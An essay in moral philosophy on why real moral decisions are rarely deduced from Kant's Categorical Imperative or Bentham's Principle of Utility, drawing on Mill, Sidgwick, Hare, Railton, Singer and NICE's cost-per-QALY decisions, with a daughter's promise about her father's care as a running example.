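# Why practical moral questions are rarely settled by applying the Categorical Imperative or the Principle of Utility

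## The two principles and what it would mean to settle a question with them

A supreme principle of morality would be a single statement from which all particular duties follow. Philosophers have proposed many, but two have drawn the most argument. Immanuel Kant set out the Categorical Imperative in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). It concerns the principles people act on and the respect they owe one another as persons. Jeremy Bentham set out the Principle of Utility, according to which the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Yet people who face a real moral question seldom seem to derive their answer from either principle, apparently even when they know both well. Perhaps nobody can reliably work out what the principles require, or perhaps the answer is clear enough but people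 trust their own judgment of the case more.

A practical moral question is one that someone has to answer by acting. Suppose a woman promised her father that she would never put him in a care home. He now has dementia, and caring for him at home is exhausting her and harming her children. She has to decide whether to keep him there.

### The Principle of Utility

Bentham defined the principle of utility as one that approves or disapproves of every action according to its tendency to increase or reduce the happiness of those whose interest is in question. He meant it for governments as well as private persons, and he took a community's interest to be simply the sum of its members' interests. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known wording in *Utilitarianism* (1861): actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness, which he defined as pleasure and the absence of pain. Later utilitarians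 disagree about what makes a life go well, and some replace pleasure with the satisfaction of desires, so the word "welfare" is useful because it doesn't assume either view.

Bentham and Mill both wrote of tendencies and degrees. *Consequentialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the stricter version that philosophers now usually discuss. An act is right if and only if the total good it does for everyone, minus the total bad, is greater than it would be for any other act the person could have done on that occasion. (If two acts tied for best, neither would be right, so some definitions say "at least as great" instead.) An act that does a lot of good can therefore be wrong because another act would have done more.

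The Principle of Utility judges an action by total welfare rather than by the number of people who gain, so the popular slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is slightly inaccurate. Suppose a measure gives nine people one unit of welfare each and takes twenty from a tenth. Most people gain, but the total falls by eleven, so the measure is wrong under the principle unless every alternative is worse. The agent also may not favour himself in the sum. In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill required a person choosing between his own happiness and other people's to be as impartial as a benevolent spectator with no stake in the choice.

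The Principle of Utility is easy to apply to Mill's example of saving someone from drowning. Suppose a strong swimmer is walking past a canal where someone is drowning. If he goes in, he will get his clothes wet and miss an appointment, but if he walks on, the person will die. Any sane assignment of numbers to these outcomes favors going in, so he doesn't need to measure anything. Mill added that the rescue is right whether the rescuer acts from duty or hopes for a reward, because he thought motives affect the worth of the person but not the rightness of the act.

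### The Categorical Imperative

Most imperatives depend on something a person wants. In one of Kant's examples, you must draw two arcs from the ends of a line if you want to bisect it. A categorical imperative applies regardless of what a person wants. Kant held that there is only one, which he stated in several formulas, and discussions of practical questions mostly use two of them.

The formula of universal law is that one should act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on. *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives its general form: I will do A, in circumstances C, in order to bring about E. The same entry follows the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls in reading the formula as a test with four steps:

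1. State the maxim of the act you propose.
2. Recast it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances acts the same way.
3. Ask whether you can even conceive of acting on your maxim in a world with that law.
4. If you can, ask whether you could rationally will to act on it in such a world.

Kant's own illustration is the lying promise. A man needs money and knows that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay it by a fixed date, which he can never do. His maxim is to borrow when he is short of money and to promise repayment, knowing that it will never happen. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises. The man's plan depends on a practice of trusting people's word, which would not exist in that world. His maxim fails at the third step, so he may not make the promise.

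Kant's objection to the false promise is that the man cannot consistently will both his own lie and a law that everyone may tell it. This is easily mistaken for a warning that lies damage trust, but one false promise will not end the practice of promising, and the argument does not require that it would. Kant also considered the worry that a lie might later harm the liar more than it helped him, and he set it aside as a question of prudence rather than duty.

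Other maxims pass the third step but fail the fourth. A comfortable person who resolves never to help anyone can conceive of a world where nobody helps, but according to Kant he cannot will it, because he will sometimes need help himself. The resulting duty is looser than the duty not to lie. He must help others sometimes and to some extent, but how much is partly up to him.

The formula of humanity is that one should treat humanity, in oneself and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". "Humanity" here is the capacity to set ends for oneself and pursue them by reason. The word "merely" matters because people use one another as means all the time. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a passenger uses a taxi driver for transport, which is permissible because the driver chose the work and can agree to the fare. A passenger who planned from the start to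 run off without paying would be using him merely as a means. The two formulas give the same result for Kant's borrower, who also uses his lender merely as a means, because the lender cannot share in the purpose of a transaction whose real terms he does not know.

### Deducing an answer

Mill thought that the main schools of moral philosophy in his day agreed on how a principle bears on a case. As he reported their view, the morality of an individual action is a matter of "the application of a law to an individual case", not of direct perception. On this application model, a person settles a moral question by deducing the answer from a supreme principle together with the facts. *Moral Reasoning* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rejects the model and notes that it would leave little for moral thinking to do, since anyone who had found the correct theory and got the non-moral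 facts right would need only ordinary logic. *Theory and Bioethics*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, calls it the "applied model", which has many critics in medical ethics.

Both easy cases fit the pattern.

| | Principle of Utility | Formula of universal law |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme principle | The right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. | It is wrong to act on a maxim that one cannot will as a universal law. |
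| Facts | Of the acts open to the swimmer, going in would produce the most welfare. | The borrower's maxim is to get money by a promise he will not keep, and he cannot will that as a universal law. |
| Verdict | Going in is the right act. | Making the promise is wrong. |

The logic is trivial, and all the difficulty lies in the middle row, which holds the facts. For the Principle of Utility, that row is a forecast of the consequences of the act someone performs and of the alternatives no one performs. For the Categorical Imperative, it combines a description of what the agent is trying to do with the result of a thought experiment, and these are facts only in a loose sense. If the forecast is unreliable, or the agent could describe the maxim in several ways, the deduction is still valid, but the person making it learns nothing from it.

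A verdict here is the answer that follows from a principle in a particular case. Consequences are what an act brings about in the world. Everyday English uses "outcome" for both, but the difference matters because a utilitarian reaches a verdict by adding up consequences and Kant does not. Kant's verdict on the lying promise is that the man must not make it. A consequence of his obeying may be that he cannot pay his rent.

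The model also requires that the derivation make a difference before we can say a person has settled a question by a principle. If the derivation had come out the other way, the person would have decided the other way. Merely acting as the principle requires is not enough. A man who jumps into a canal without a thought to rescue someone does what the Principle of Utility requires, even if he has never heard of it. Quoting the principle afterwards to defend a decision already made is not enough either.

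### Criterion and decision procedure

The application model also assumes that a person can use the principle. A criterion of rightness is an account of what makes acts right, whether or not anyone can consult it, while a decision procedure is a method for deciding what to do. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that many attacks on utilitarianism fail because critics confuse the two, showing that the principle is hard to apply and concluding that it is false.

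Outside ethics too, what determines whether an action succeeds can differ from how people decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism points out that the laws of physics determine where a golf ball lands, but golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. Similarly, a good investment is one with a high total return, but an investor who tries to pick the highest return may do worse than one who buys an index fund.

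Bergström (1996), in *Reflections on Consequentialism*, gives an example in which he is about to go to the cinema when it occurs to him that he could buy a lottery ticket instead and give any winnings to Oxfam. Ten thousand tickets remain unsold, buyers may ask for any number, and the winning number is 4711. He is able to ask for that ticket, and the consequences would be far better than those of seeing a film. So if the Principle of Utility is a criterion of rightness, applied to actual consequences, the right act is to buy ticket 4711. But the principle is useless to him as a decision procedure, because he has no way of finding out which number will win. Bergström presents this as an objection, since he thinks a moral norm that nobody can act on fails to serve its purpose. Many utilitarians would accept his description of the case but deny that it counts against their view.

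Kant's principle looks more like a method for answering moral questions. Kant wrote that the "shortest and least deceptive way" to learn whether a lying promise accords with duty is to ask himself whether he would be content to have his maxim hold as a universal law. He thought this test required no experience of the world. The application model needs a principle that is both a true account of what makes acts right and a workable method. The model would therefore fail if the principle were true but unworkable as a method.

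### Two kinds of distrust

Bentham saw early on that people resist his principle for different reasons. He wrote that nearly everyone had quarrelled with it at some time, either because they did not always understand how to apply it or because of some prejudice that they were afraid to examine or could not bear to give up. The division is a good one without the word "prejudice", which presupposes that the principle is right and the objector wrong.

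Some people doubt that anyone can reliably reach the verdict. Kant gave a reason for this doubt when he discussed the pursuit of one's own happiness. A person who seeks wealth may get envy and worry with it, and a long life may turn out to be a long misery. Kant concluded that a person would have to be omniscient to know for certain what would make him happy. He was writing about prudence, but a utilitarian has the same problem with everybody's happiness. Kant's own test raises a similar doubt, because there may be no single correct way to state a maxim.

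Other people work out what a principle requires and do not believe it. The standard example is Transplant, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism. Five hospital patients will each die without a new organ. A sixth person, in for routine tests, is a match for all of them. A doctor could kill him and save the five, the recipients would recover, and nobody would find out. Five lives hold more welfare than one, so the Principle of Utility seems to require the killing, and most people find that abominable. The example stipulates everything they might want to know, so more information would not settle the matter. Some people reject Kant's conclusions in the same way. He held that a man whose troubles have left him without hope may not take his own life. Someone who thinks that a patient in incurable agony may do so can follow every step of Kant's reasoning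 and still reject his conclusion.

One way to tell these attitudes apart is to imagine that the woman who made the promise could ask an infallible adviser which choice would produce the greatest total welfare, and get a clear answer. If she would then act on it, she had lacked only a reliable way to find the answer. If she would still hesitate, better forecasts would not have settled the question for her. Real people have no such adviser and can easily misreport their own reasons. Someone who dislikes where a calculation is heading may reject it on the grounds that the figures are uncertain.

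### A claim about practice

The claim that people rarely settle moral questions by these principles is empirical, so evidence could show it to be false. The founders of both theories would have disputed it. Kant wrote that ordinary human reason has the principle "always before its eyes" and uses it like a compass, without stating it in abstract form and without help from philosophy. Bentham wrote that most people, on most occasions of their lives, embrace the principle of utility without thinking of it. Mill attributed whatever consistency people's moral beliefs have to the influence of a standard they do not recognise. None of them offered anything that would now count as evidence, and it is hard to see how Kant and Bentham could both be right about the same people. But they may be right that people use a principle without citing it, which a count of explicit citations would miss. It is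 also possible that most people never consult either principle because they have never encountered it. In that case, neither kind of distrust would explain much of ordinary behaviour, and both would matter mainly for people with some training in ethics.

Even if practical moral questions are rarely settled by applying either principle, that refutes neither. Kant said explicitly that a duty does not depend on anyone having fulfilled it, so reason could require everyone to be honest in friendship even if there had never been an honest friend. A utilitarian can similarly say that which act would produce the most welfare does not depend on whether anybody worked it out.

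Whether disuse counts against a principle depends on the reason for it. If people don't use a principle because nobody can work out its verdicts, that counts against the application model. It also counts against the principle if a moral theory must be able to guide deliberation, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning mentions some theories would fail. If people reject a clear verdict after careful reflection, they are setting a considered judgment against the principle, one they hold with confidence and formed in good conditions for judging. The same entry holds that such judgments can overturn a moral theory. A utilitarian who regards the judgment as a prejudice in Bentham's sense will say that we should give up the judgment instead.

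## The case for deciding by principle

Bentham thought that people who judge conduct without a principle are only reporting their likes and dislikes. In the second chapter of his *Introduction*, he listed phrases other moralists relied on, such as "moral sense", "common sense" and "law of nature", and argued that each let the writer treat his own sentiment as a reason for itself. Suppose two people disagree about whether charging high interest on a loan is wrong. They can't take the argument further if each can only say how the practice strikes him, but if both accept the Principle of Utility, they can at least ask what happens to borrowers when nobody may lend at high rates.

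### Bentham's calculation

A standard of this kind needs some way of measuring, and Bentham gave one in the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. The value of a pleasure or pain to one person depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Two more dimensions matter when someone is judging an act. Fecundity is the chance that a pleasure will lead to more pleasures, or a pain to more pains. Purity is the chance that it will not lead to its opposite. The seventh dimension, extent, is the number of people whom the act affects. The calculation then runs as follows:

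1. Choose one of the people whose interests the act most directly affects.
2. Value each pleasure and each pain that the act would first produce for that person.
3. Value the later pleasures and pains that would follow from those.
4. Add up the pleasures, add up the pains, and take the difference.
5. Do the same for everyone else, and combine the results.

The woman who promised never to put her father in a care home could start Bentham's calculation with herself. Moving him would bring her strong, almost certain and probably lasting relief. The relief would also have some fecundity, because it would help her sleep better and lose her temper less. But she would feel guilty too, perhaps for years. She would then do the same calculation for her father and each of her children. Bentham gave no unit of intensity, so she would have to guess how much of her own relief makes up for one of her father's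 frightened nights.

Bentham did not expect the calculation to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment", or before every act of a legislature or court. He thought people could still keep it in view, and that their reasoning would be more exact the closer it came to the full process. Mill later left most everyday decisions to secondary principles, such as the rule against lying. Someone who only approximates the calculation has not strictly deduced a verdict, but on Bentham's view the full calculation is still the standard for their reasoning.

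He also denied that the method was new. He pointed out that buyers of land value an estate more highly the longer they will hold it, the surer they are of getting it and the sooner it will be theirs, which are three of his seven dimensions. But he conceded in the same passage that buyers ignore intensity, fecundity and purity, because these depend on what each owner does with the land. So his best example of people using the calculation covers only the parts that are easy to measure. It also concerns people pursuing their own interest, who don't need to weigh it against anyone else's.

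### Kant's compass

Kant thought that people could manage without such arithmetic. He wrote in the *Groundwork* that ordinary reason, with the principle as its compass, can tell in every case what accords with duty and what conflicts with it. He also wrote in the preface that even the most ordinary understanding can easily learn to judge moral matters very accurately.

If that is true, it is hard to see why anyone needs moral philosophy. Kant answered that people naturally tend to argue against the strict laws of duty and bend them to fit what they want, and that morals stay open to "all sorts of corruption" while people lack the supreme norm for judging them. On his account, a person who does wrong usually wants everyone else to follow the rule while he makes an exception for himself, just this once. The man who borrows on a lying promise will find it harder to hide that exception from himself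 if he asks whether he could will his maxim as a universal law.

This is a good argument for having some such test, but less clearly one for deducing answers from it. Kant said that moral laws require a power of judgment sharpened by experience, partly to tell which cases they apply to. He argued elsewhere that no further rule could supply that power.

The compass claim also rests on little evidence. Kant reached it by analysing judgments that he took any sane adult to share, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on his moral philosophy, many people would now regard him as too optimistic about the extent of moral agreement. If two people share a principle but reach conflicting conclusions, at least one of them is misapplying it.

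### Sidgwick's arbiter

The Cambridge utilitarian Henry Sidgwick made disagreement part of his case. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he examined the duties that educated people of his time recognised, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, and asked whether any could serve as a self-evident first principle. Such a principle would have to be clear and precise, hold up under careful reflection and be consistent with other self-evident principles. It would also have to be free of serious dispute among people whose judgment is as good as one's own.

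He found that nearly everyone accepts common-sense duties, but only while the duties stay vague. Everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but they disagree about whether a promise still binds after circumstances have changed a great deal, or when keeping it would harm the person it was made to. The woman caring for her father may face both problems, and he may no longer be able to release her from her promise.

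According to Sidgwick, when two duties conflict, utility is "naturally called in as arbiter". When people disagree about what a single rule means, each side defends its reading by pointing to the good it does, even while insisting that the rule is self-evident. A dispute that becomes one about consequences may have begun with honesty, for example. Someone who thinks a doctor may keep a grim diagnosis from a patient will say the patient is happier not knowing, and an opponent will say that patients stop trusting doctors who do this.

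Sidgwick allowed that the morality of common sense might be perfectly adequate for "common people in common circumstances". On his view, the arbiter matters mainly when duties conflict or no duty clearly applies. This limits his claim, but most of the questions that people find hard arise in those cases.

Even so, the argument shows at most that people need some way of settling conflicts. Sidgwick granted that in such disputes they commonly refer to social wellbeing, which may not be the same as total happiness. People can also weigh wellbeing as one consideration without using it to judge all the others. The daughter may think hard about whom her decision would hurt and still believe that her promise matters apart from that. And the need for a way to settle conflicts isn't evidence that a particular principle is the right one. Kant declined to argue for his own principle in this way, because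 he thought that ease of use does not securely prove a principle correct and tends to make us partial to it.

### Custom, bad theory and reform

In *Why Practice Needs Ethical Theory* (2000), Martha Nussbaum defends theory against those who would rather rely on perceiving each case well. She argues that people who set ethical theory aside fall back on custom, which may be unjust, or on bad theories they have picked up without noticing, such as crude economic models of what people value. An official who claims to have no theory may still assume that whatever people pay for must be good for them.

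This is probably the best reason to distrust anyone who says they just look at the facts. But it supports theory in general more than either supreme principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bioethics sets out Nussbaum's criteria for an ethical theory. Such a theory must give recommendations about practical problems, show how to test beliefs and rules, and systematise and extend what we already believe. It must also be explicit, universalizable and to some degree abstract. A theory with five basic principles and no supreme principle above them could meet all these criteria.

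The argument from reform starts from Sidgwick's view that a philosopher should tell people "what they ought to think" and not merely report what they already think. He saw that adopting utilitarianism would make no practical difference if it matched common sense exactly. So the principle should be most useful where common opinion is wrong, and Bentham supplies two examples.

In a footnote to his *Introduction*, Bentham argued that what matters about an animal is whether it can suffer, and that its inability to reason or talk is beside the point. He compared the treatment of animals with the treatment of slaves and hoped that the law would one day protect both. (He had no objection to eating meat, because he thought that the animals were no worse off for being dead.)

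The second example is an essay he wrote in about 1785 on sex between men, which English law then punished with death. He examined the alleged harms. He found no pain to the participants, since both consented. When writers feared for the size of the population, he replied that if this justified burning such men alive, monks deserved a slower fire. He said he had tormented himself for years looking for a sufficient ground for the law's severity, but "upon the principle of utility I can find none". England and Wales did not legalise sex between men until 1967.

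By Bentham's own account, the derivation made a difference here, because he looked for a justification of the law and gave up when he could not derive one from the principle. It is much less clear that the theory changed anyone else's practice. He never published the essay, which first appeared in print in 1978, and revolutionary France dropped the offence from its penal code in 1791 independently of it. Concern for animals did not start with utilitarians either. In his footnote, Bentham credits Hindu and Muslim traditions with some attention to animals' interests, and the evangelical William Wilberforce helped found England's first society against animal cruelty in 1824.

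Sidgwick's own reading of history also fits poorly with the idea that theory leads moral change. He thought moral codes had moved closer to utilitarianism over time, but he found little sign that people had changed them by reasoning from utility. The further back he looked, the less people seemed to connect their rules with general happiness. He blamed the faults of earlier codes at least as much on a lack of sympathy as on a lack of intelligence, since people often saw how their conduct affected others and did not much care.

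Anyone who defends deciding by principle has to explain Kant's own judgments. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he recommended castration as the punishment for "pederasty", by which he meant sex between men, and he denied the vote to all women. He had thought about his supreme principle more carefully than anyone alive, yet his conclusions were the prejudices of his time, in a harsh form. Many modern Kantians reply that he misapplied the principle and that the formula of humanity supports the opposite conclusions. They may well be right, but in that case having the principle did not stop even its author from following custom. Utilitarians have done similar things. Sidgwick explained the greater stress on chastity in women than in men by a difference, "real or apparent", in its usefulness, but someone could give that sort of explanation for almost any custom.

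### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economics is the field where people are most likely to derive decisions from something like the Principle of Utility. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments the National Health Service (NHS) in England has to fund. It measures their benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. A year in a state with half the value of full health counts as 0.5, and so do six months in full health.

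Most of Bentham's dimensions have a counterpart here. The quality score corresponds roughly to intensity, and length of life to duration. Economists put probabilities into their models, discount benefits that come later and add up the results across patients.

Suppose that patients with some disease live for four years at a quality of 0.5 on the current treatment, which comes to 2 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A new drug would give them five years at 0.7, or 3.5 QALYs, and would cost £42,000 more per patient. Leaving discounting aside, the drug gains 1.5 QALYs at £28,000 each. The NHS has a fixed budget, so whether that is a good price depends on what else the money could do. If the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, then for each patient given the drug, other patients lose 1.68 QALYs, which is more than the 1.5 gained. Nobody knows who those other patients are, but the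 calculation still includes their losses, as Bentham's would.

NICE long used a standard range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 it confirmed a government decision to raise this to £25,000 to £35,000, and its committees have used the new range since April 2026. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* describes this as the first formal increase since NICE began in 1999. The NICE manual (NICE 2022, last updated March 2026) requires a stronger case for a treatment as its cost per QALY rises, and neither end of the range is a strict cut-off.

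These calculations do affect decisions. *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use* (Bone, 2026) reports that NICE turned down lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV, in draft guidance in September 2026, although it accepted that the drug reduces risk more than tablets do. In *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP*, Collins (2026), a critic of the decision, blames the manufacturer's price, which put the drug's cost above roughly £30,000 per QALY in NICE's modelling. A low enough price might have reversed the decision.

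However, NICE does not simply maximise health, because it can give extra weight to benefits for people with severe conditions. Suppose people of the same age and sex without the disease could expect 16 QALYs. Patients on the current treatment can expect 2, so they lose 14, or 87.5% of their expected health. For a loss of that size, NICE can multiply the drug's benefit by 1.2 (the weight is 1.7 for the most severe conditions). The gain of 1.5 QALYs then counts as 1.8. The table compares this weighted gain with the health that other patients lose, at three possible costs of producing a QALY elsewhere in the NHS.

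| Cost of a QALY elsewhere | QALYs that other patients lose | Net result, unweighted | Net result with severity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| £13,000 | 3.23 | −1.73 | −1.43 |
| £25,000 | 1.68 | −0.18 | +0.12 |
| £35,000 | 1.20 | +0.30 | +0.60 |

In the middle row, the drug lowers the total health of the population but counts as a gain once the severity weight is applied. NICE openly accepts this because it holds that there is a moral reason to value these patients' benefits more. For very rare diseases, its range starts at £100,000 per QALY and can reach £300,000, and committees may also be flexible when a treatment would substantially affect health inequalities. Under the Principle of Utility, a unit of welfare counts the same whoever receives it, so a utilitarian could accept these adjustments only if they captured welfare that the QALY misses.

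The top row may be the realistic one. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, put the cost of one more QALY in the NHS at about £13,000. On that figure, funding the drug in the example loses more than twice as much health as it gains. They object that the government raised the range under pressure from the United States and drug companies, without any evidence that NHS money now buys less health. NICE replies that the effect on other services varies and that many of the medicines it recommends cost less than the threshold. *Beyond the Margin*, a study of NHS spending, estimates a much higher average cost per QALY, between £30,300 and £44,150, but an average doesn't show what the next £42,000 would buy.

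NICE has a fixed budget to consider, one kind of benefit to measure and staff to measure it, and it makes the same sort of decision dozens of times a year. Health agencies in several other countries, including Australia and Canada, assess treatments similarly, and Oregon ranked treatments for its public insurance programme in the early 1990s. Bentham's method suits public bodies like these much better than it suits a private person such as the woman deciding about her father, who has one decision to make and no agreed scale for the things that worry her.

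### Singer's famine argument

The usual model of applied utilitarianism for private decisions is Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer, a utilitarian, wrote it while millions of refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care. He concluded that people in rich countries ought to give away far more than they do, and that this giving is a duty rather than charity.

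Singer did not use the Principle of Utility as a premise. He assumed that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. His main premise was that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought to wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. He then argued that it makes no moral difference how far away the victim is or how many other people could help.

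Singer's main premise is less demanding than the Principle of Utility. It requires people to prevent bad things, but not to produce as much good as they can. It also leaves open what counts as comparably important, so the doctor in Transplant could accept it and still refuse to kill one patient to save five. Singer also offered a weaker version, which requires us to help only when we would sacrifice nothing morally significant, and he thought even this would greatly change how people live. A Kantian who believes in a duty to help others could accept that version without much trouble.

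Singer presented the pond as an application of his premise, but most readers probably reason from the pond to the premise. They are certain that one should save the child, and they find the premise plausible because it explains why. Those who want to resist his conclusion mostly look for a relevant difference between the pond and Bengal, and they seldom attack utilitarianism. His argument relies on a mid-level principle, which is more general than a verdict on a single case but much less general than a supreme principle.

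An argument for aid may not need even a general premise. In *Theory vs Anti-Theory in Ethics*, a summary of his own work, Cullity describes a 1994 paper arguing that it is wrong for affluent people not to contribute to international aid. He claims to show this using only the practical reasoning of a kind and just person, without an ethical theory to justify that reasoning. Singer's argument, by contrast, needs a general premise because readers can be sure they should save the child in the pond without knowing what they owe strangers in Bengal.

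## The view that the principles are standards of rightness and not methods of deciding

Singer is a utilitarian, but he argued for famine relief from a premise that people who reject utilitarianism can accept. Most utilitarians would consider this consistent, because they treat the Principle of Utility as a standard of rightness and leave open how people should decide what to do. Many Kantians now take a similar view of the Categorical Imperative. If these views are right, a supreme principle can be true even though people seldom use it to make decisions and might make worse ones if they tried.

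### Mill's secondary principles

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill answered critics who complained that nobody has time to work out how an act will affect the general happiness before doing it. He replied that, by the same reasoning, nobody could live by Christianity, because there isn't time to read the Old and New Testaments before every act. He argued that people have had the whole history of the species to learn which kinds of act do harm, so someone tempted to steal doesn't have to begin by investigating whether theft makes people unhappy.

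Secondary principles, such as the rules against theft and lying, sum up this experience. Mill compared them to the Nautical Almanac, a yearly book of tables giving the predicted positions of the sun, moon and stars. A navigator measures the angle of the sun above the horizon and uses the tables to work out where the ship is. Astronomers prepare the almanac in advance, so sailors "go to sea with it ready calculated", but navigation still depends on astronomy.

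Mill thought the rules had exceptions. People could break the rule against lying, for example, to keep information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill, and he wanted them to use utility to decide where such exceptions end. Utility would also decide between conflicting secondary principles, and Mill thought people need to appeal to the first principle only in these conflicts. He also thought most people rarely get a chance to benefit the public on a large scale, so they usually need to consider only the few people their act affects.

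This only partly helps the woman who promised never to put her father in a care home. Because of the rule against theft, she need not consider paying for a nurse out of her employer's till. But her duty to keep her promise conflicts with her duty to protect her children, so Mill would have her apply the Principle of Utility after all. The almanac comparison is also weakest here, because astronomers can check their tables against the sky, while she will never see how the other choice would have turned out.

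### Hare's two levels

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare worked out in more detail when a person should rely on rules and when he should reason beyond them. *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978) starts with an example in which Hare has promised his children a picnic on the river, but an old friend from Australia turns up, in Oxford for one afternoon, and wants to see the colleges. Hare thinks he ought to keep his promise and ought to show his friend round, but he cannot do both.

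Both thoughts belong to what Hare calls the intuitive level of moral thinking, where people rely on fairly simple principles absorbed from their upbringing. The principles have to be simple because nobody could learn very complicated ones, and because a principle that fitted one situation in every detail would be no use in the next. Hare compares a person without such principles to a driver who has forgotten everything he learned and has to decide from scratch, at each moment, how to use the wheel and the brake.

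Simple principles also guard against self-serving judgment. Someone in trouble can easily persuade himself that a lie will do him a lot of good and hardly hurt anyone. Suppose a man will be tempted to lie a hundred times. Ten of the lies would do 5 units of good each, and the other ninety would do 2 units of harm each. A perfect judge would tell only the ten good lies and produce 50 units of good. An ordinary man who tries to do the same might also tell thirty of the harmful ones because they suit him. He would then do 50 units of good and 60 of harm, a net loss of 10. If he never lied, he would do no good or harm, so the simple rule gives a better result than his own judgment, even though it gives the wrong answer ten times.

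The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes this as a difference between observance utility and acceptance utility. Observance utility is the good that comes of people doing what a principle requires, and acceptance utility is roughly the good that comes of their intending to do it. A rule that permits adultery when a marriage is already breaking up might have the higher observance utility. But a flat ban may have the higher acceptance utility if enough would-be seducers are good at convincing themselves that a marriage is breaking up.

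Hare's second level is critical thinking, which makes no appeal to moral intuitions. It has three steps:

1. Describe the situation, the possible acts and their consequences without naming anyone.
2. Accept that any judgment about this situation must also hold for every situation exactly like it, including imaginary ones in which you occupy each of the other people's positions.
3. Look for a judgment that you can accept whichever position you occupy.

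In the picnic case, Hare would have to imagine being each disappointed child as well as the friend who may not be back for years. He argues that the only judgment anyone could accept from every position is the one that is best overall for everyone concerned. Critical thinking would therefore produce the same verdicts as the Principle of Utility. This is the most disputed part of his theory, since it derives a whole morality from the logic of words such as "ought". But a utilitarian who rejects the derivation can still use the two levels of thinking.

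A conflict between principles is the clearest signal to move from the intuitive level to the critical one. Any new situation may also call for critical thinking, because it may differ from familiar ones in some way that matters. People also need critical thinking to choose which principles to teach. Hare does not say how often anyone should do it. He describes an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who needs only critical thinking, and a "prole", a name from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who is incapable of it. He says everyone is a bit of both, and how far people should trust themselves to think like an archangel depends on their own powers of thought and character.

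That advice is sensible, but it doesn't help the daughter much. She is tired and has a lot to gain from one of the answers, so she has good reason to distrust her own critical thinking. She can't rely on her principles either, because they conflict. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes, and that people often have no ready-made rule, so they would need critical thinking very frequently. Hare's own picnic example suggests that McDonough is right, since most parents face a conflict of that size every few weeks.

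### Railton's husband

Mill and Hare recommend rules mainly because people are ignorant, hurried or biased. Peter Railton goes further and describes a man who knows what would do the most good, does something else, and is right to be the kind of person who does so.

The ideal figure in Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) is a sophisticated consequentialist, who is committed to living so as to do the most good but not to any particular way of making decisions. He may find that calculating gets in his way, as a tennis player may win more when he stops thinking about winning. But he would try to change his life if he came to think it was morally indefensible.

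Railton's example is Juan, whose job lets him see his wife, Linda, only every other week. One week she seems low, and he decides to make an extra trip to see her. If he stayed at home, he could send the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton asks us to suppose that Juan makes the trip even though he knows the well would do more good, even after counting Linda's unhappiness, his own guilt and any damage to the marriage.

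Railton's verdict is that Juan acts wrongly. But a Juan who would have stayed at home and written the cheque would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might well become more cynical and self-centred, and do less good over his life as a whole. So the Principle of Utility, or something close to it, can support Juan's having a character that sometimes leads him to break it knowingly. (Railton counts goods such as friendship and autonomy as well as happiness, which does not affect the argument.)

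Railton says that calling the visit wrong, which may seem harsh, means only that a better act was available, and that whether to blame Juan is a separate matter. He also suspects that people who find the visit right are partly reacting to the sort of man who would stay at home. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that both a consequentialist's motives and the conditions that govern them threaten his friendships. Linda might reasonably mind that Juan's commitment to her depends on its being good for the world, even if he never thinks about that when he buys the ticket.

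Whatever the example shows about friendship, it separates the rightness of an act from the decision to do it about as completely as possible. Juan has no doubts about the facts or the verdict, yet the verdict does not settle what he does. The daughter might take some comfort from this if her devotion to her father makes her a better person overall. But she has to decide about the care home soon, and nobody can change their character that quickly.

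### Specific duties in Kant and his followers

Kant did not expect people to get every duty directly from the Categorical Imperative. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he set out a system of more specific duties, some of which the law may enforce and some of which it may not. He said that such a work needs principles of application that take account of human nature, which we know only from experience. Most of his arguments about personal ethics rely on the dignity of humanity. For example, a person must not grovel to win favours, because he has the same dignity as anyone else, and he must not mock other people or spread scandal about them, because they have it too.

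These duties are still quite general, and Kant followed many of them with "casuistical questions" that he mostly left open. He also denied that two duties can conflict. He wrote that only the grounds of duties can conflict, and that the stronger ground then prevails. He gave no scale for comparing their strength, so the daughter would learn that she has only one duty, but not which one it is.

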